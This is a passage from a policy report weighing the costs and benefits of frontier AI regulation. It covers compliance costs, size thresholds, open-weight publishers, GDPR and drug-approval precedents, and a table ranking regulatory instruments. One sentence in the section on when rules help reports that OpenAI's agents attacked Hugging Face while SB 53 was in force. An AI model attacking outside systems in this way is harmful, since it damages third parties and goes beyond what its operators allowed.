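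Contracts may change as well. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the Illinois law will probably affect how businesses choose AI suppliers and plan for incidents. Tam, in *United States*, advises businesses to review their contracts, limit what AI agents may do and prepare ways to suspend them. A lawyer's review might cost a small company more than the price increase, though restricting agents is sensible even without a law.

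Interruptions in service are a greater danger. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model for 18 days with almost no warning. A start-up can prepare by keeping its product compatible with a second company's model, but then its engineers have to test everything on both. Advance notice would help customers when safety allows it.

### Developers approaching a threshold

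Compliance costs take up a larger share of the investment in smaller models, so they burden smaller developers more. The Future Society estimates that these costs equal 0.07 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations, 0.42 percent at 10^25 and 1.34 percent at 10^24.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, similarly argued on 30 November that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and help well-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The European figures support the direction of his argument but suggest the burden would be small, since compliance would cost about €1 million for a model that takes €234 million to build. His objection would be stronger if the law also required outside evaluators to work inside the company all year.

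A threshold can also encourage companies to stay just below it. Many French labour rules begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, used records of French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found that many stayed just under 50 employees. It estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. A fast-growing AI company is unlikely to turn away customers to keep its revenue below $500 million, but it might stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations if more training would improve the model only slightly. Phasing in the duties, as the FRONTIER Act partly does with its three tiers, reduces this incentive.

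### Publishers of open-weight models

Writing a transparency report costs a developer that releases open weights about as much as it costs any other developer. The EU's code exempts free and open-source models from its transparency chapter unless they pose a systemic risk, according to interface, a think tank.

Rules that assume a developer can correct a mistake after release are much harder on publishers of open-source models, who cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts open-source release as deployment, so its minimum fine of $1 million a day could apply to them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under liability rules, a publisher might also be sued over a version that a stranger had altered.

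A cautious developer would respond by testing for longer, publishing weaker models or keeping its best weights private. Much of the harm would fall on academic researchers and small companies, which often need the weights to study a model or adapt it cheaply. One compromise is for the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a few months, then publish the weights if no serious danger appears. This would delay researchers without shutting them out, but it would not reveal dangers that emerge only after someone removes the safeguards.

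### What earlier regulation did

The best-known warning comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the store and that new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The drop in new apps was more serious because some would have become popular. They estimated that the law reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run.

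Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Their 2018 working paper estimated that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly EU deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised fell by 39.6 percent. The paper covered only the first few months under GDPR, when uncertainty was greatest. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison would also exaggerate Europe's loss.

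These percentages do not carry over to SB 53, because GDPR covered almost every business that handled Europeans' personal data, including app makers with one or two employees, while the frontier laws put their main duties on a handful of very large companies. The economists' method of looking for products that never appeared does carry over. GDPR would be a much better guide if legislators extended frontier duties to every business that uses or modifies a model.

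Drug regulation is a closer precedent for licensing. Since 1962, American companies have had to prove that a drug works before selling it. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the average number of new drugs a year had fallen from about 41 before the change to about 16 afterwards. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, so the American law probably caused only part of the fall. The count leaves out the value of keeping useless drugs off the market. Still, it suggests that requiring permission can do far more harm by reducing the number of new products than by adding paperwork.

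### When rules might help innovation

In arguing for SB 53, Scott Wiener said that "safety does not stifle success". Supporters of regulation often go further and argue that people will use AI more if they trust it. For a 2025 report with the accounting firm KPMG, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70 percent thought AI needed regulation and only 46 percent were willing to trust it. But 66 percent already used it regularly, so distrust had not stopped most of them from using it. The argument is more plausible for hospitals and banks, which have more to lose from an unreliable model than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

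Rules can also correct a market failure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider and the businesses that build on its model, where both sides spend money on safety and accidents add to costs. Suppose the provider could save each of 1,000 customers $10,000 in accidents by spending $4 million. Together they would gain $6 million, but if customers could not tell that the model was safer, they would not pay more for it, and the provider might not spend the money. A rule requiring the work would then leave the industry better off, though a rule requiring $15 million of work for the same result would leave it $5 million worse off.

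A serious accident can be expensive for the company responsible. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. The accident did not ruin the whole industry, as Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding. In AI, at more than $500,000 a day, three days of OpenAI's review of its old logs would cost about as much as The Future Society estimates for all of a model's compliance work.

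The saving counts in favour of a rule only if the rule prevents accidents. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain, partly because outside checks remain limited. The benefits of the current laws are therefore no better established than their costs. For the largest developers, however, the known costs are low enough that preventing one major incident would repay them many times over.

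### Burdens compared

The table ranks the instruments by their likely burden on a large developer, from lowest to highest. The ranking is a judgment, and the details of a law could change it. The $600 billion estimate for preemption is too flawed to use here.

| Instrument | Likely burden | Main source of cost or saving | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption with a ceiling | Negative, since it removes duties | Fewer filings and, in Illinois, no state audit | Weak; no reliable estimate of the saving |
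| Pledges | Very low | Staff time, which the company can cut at will | Moderate; several years of practice but no published accounts |
| Disclosure | Low | Evaluations, documents and incident reports | Moderate; forecasts from supporters and critics agree on the rough scale |
| Compliance audit | Low to moderate | Auditors' fees and access to confidential records | Weak; the first state requirement starts in 2028 |
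| Assessment by an independent verification organization | Moderate | Repeated testing and disputes over acceptable risk | Weak; no frontier developer has yet had to undergo it |
| Liability | Low in most years, very high after a disaster | Damages, insurance and legal caution | Weak; few relevant court cases |
| Emergency order | Low until officials use it, then very high | Lost sales and stranded customers | Weak; one 18-day suspension under export controls |
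| Licensing | High | Delay and products that never appear | Moderate for drugs, weak for AI |
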